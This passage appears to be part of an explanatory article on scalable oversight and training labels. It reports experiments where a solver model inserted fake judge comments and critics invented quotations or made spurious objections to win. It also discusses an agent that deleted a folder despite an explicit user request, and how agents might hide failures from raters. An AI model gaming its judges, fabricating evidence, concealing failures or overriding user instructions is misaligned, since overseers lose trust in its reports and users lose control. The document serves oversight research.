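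Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The solver now exploited the judge faster, even with a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique.

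The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy, but that its critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

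Some critics were told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but they learned to argue against nearly everything, just like critics told to find fault. With the weakened judge, critics routinely invented quotations from the solution. Software could have caught these by checking them against the solution's text.

### Would it work with human reviewers?

The experiment supports using a critic when the judge is weaker than the agent, but it covers only part of the problem with human reviewers. The judge saw the whole math problem and written solution, so it lacked skill more than evidence, whereas the reviewer of the deleted folder lacks evidence.

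Math problems also have definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be harder to resist on questions that don't. Their judge and solver were similar models, so human reviewers might not share the judge's weaknesses. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so a team would probably have to train a model to imitate its reviewers. The agent could then exploit that model's errors as well as the reviewers' own.

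They also point out that developers may well use older AI models to judge newer ones, which is closer to their setup. For human reviewers, a team would have to test whether accuracy on cases with known answers holds up as training continues.

### Before the labels go into training

The simplest remedy is to show raters what happened. Lang and colleagues hope their results will lead researchers to make sure raters see everything. For long logs, this means including whatever the agent has a reason to hide. Software outside the agent's control should record each command, whether it failed and any error message, so that the agent can't hide a failure from raters.

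If raters can't see everything, the team should store what they saw with each label:

| Field | Entry for the deleted folder |
|---|---|
| Reviewer saw | The agent's summary and the code changes |
| Reviewer knew from elsewhere | A ticket from May 3 approving the deletion |
| Reviewer did not see | The log, including the request from May 6 |
| First label | Acceptable, on partial evidence |
| Label after both sides shared their evidence | Violation: the request is newer, and nobody found a withdrawal |
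| Agent could see | The request, but not the ticket |

A label based on partial evidence can still be useful for the part of the work the reviewer saw, such as whether the summary was clear. It shouldn't count as approval of actions they couldn't see. A verdict of "cannot tell" should be treated as no label, because counting it as "acceptable" would reward an agent for leaving reviewers without the evidence they need.

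When a human reviewer and an AI overseer turn out to disagree because they saw different evidence, the team should correct the label before training any AI on it, including the overseer. If developers train an overseer on the full log with the label "acceptable", it learns to ignore requests like the one in step 6.

The last row of the table matters because training on a correct verdict can teach the agent the wrong behavior. If the ticket had been newer than the request, the deletion would have been acceptable, but the agent would still have ignored an explicit instruction without knowing about the ticket. Rewarding the deletion would teach the agent to ignore such instructions again. The team should therefore store one label for whether the outcome was acceptable and another for whether the agent acted well given what it could see, and train the agent on the second.

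If the team corrects only the disputed cases and the overseer notices half of these deletions, the other half still earn full reward. Once the team knows what kind of evidence was missing, it should find the other labels made without it and have someone judge those cases again. This would include, for example, every approved deletion where the reviewer didn't see the user's messages about the folder.

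Random checks of the full record can cover gaps that nobody has noticed yet. Like random checks of a debater's claims, they discourage hidden shortcuts in training only if the penalty for being caught is large enough.

Correcting a label doesn't undo training on the old one. The team should record which labels went into each version of a model, so it can retrain the model or at least test for the behavior the wrong labels rewarded.
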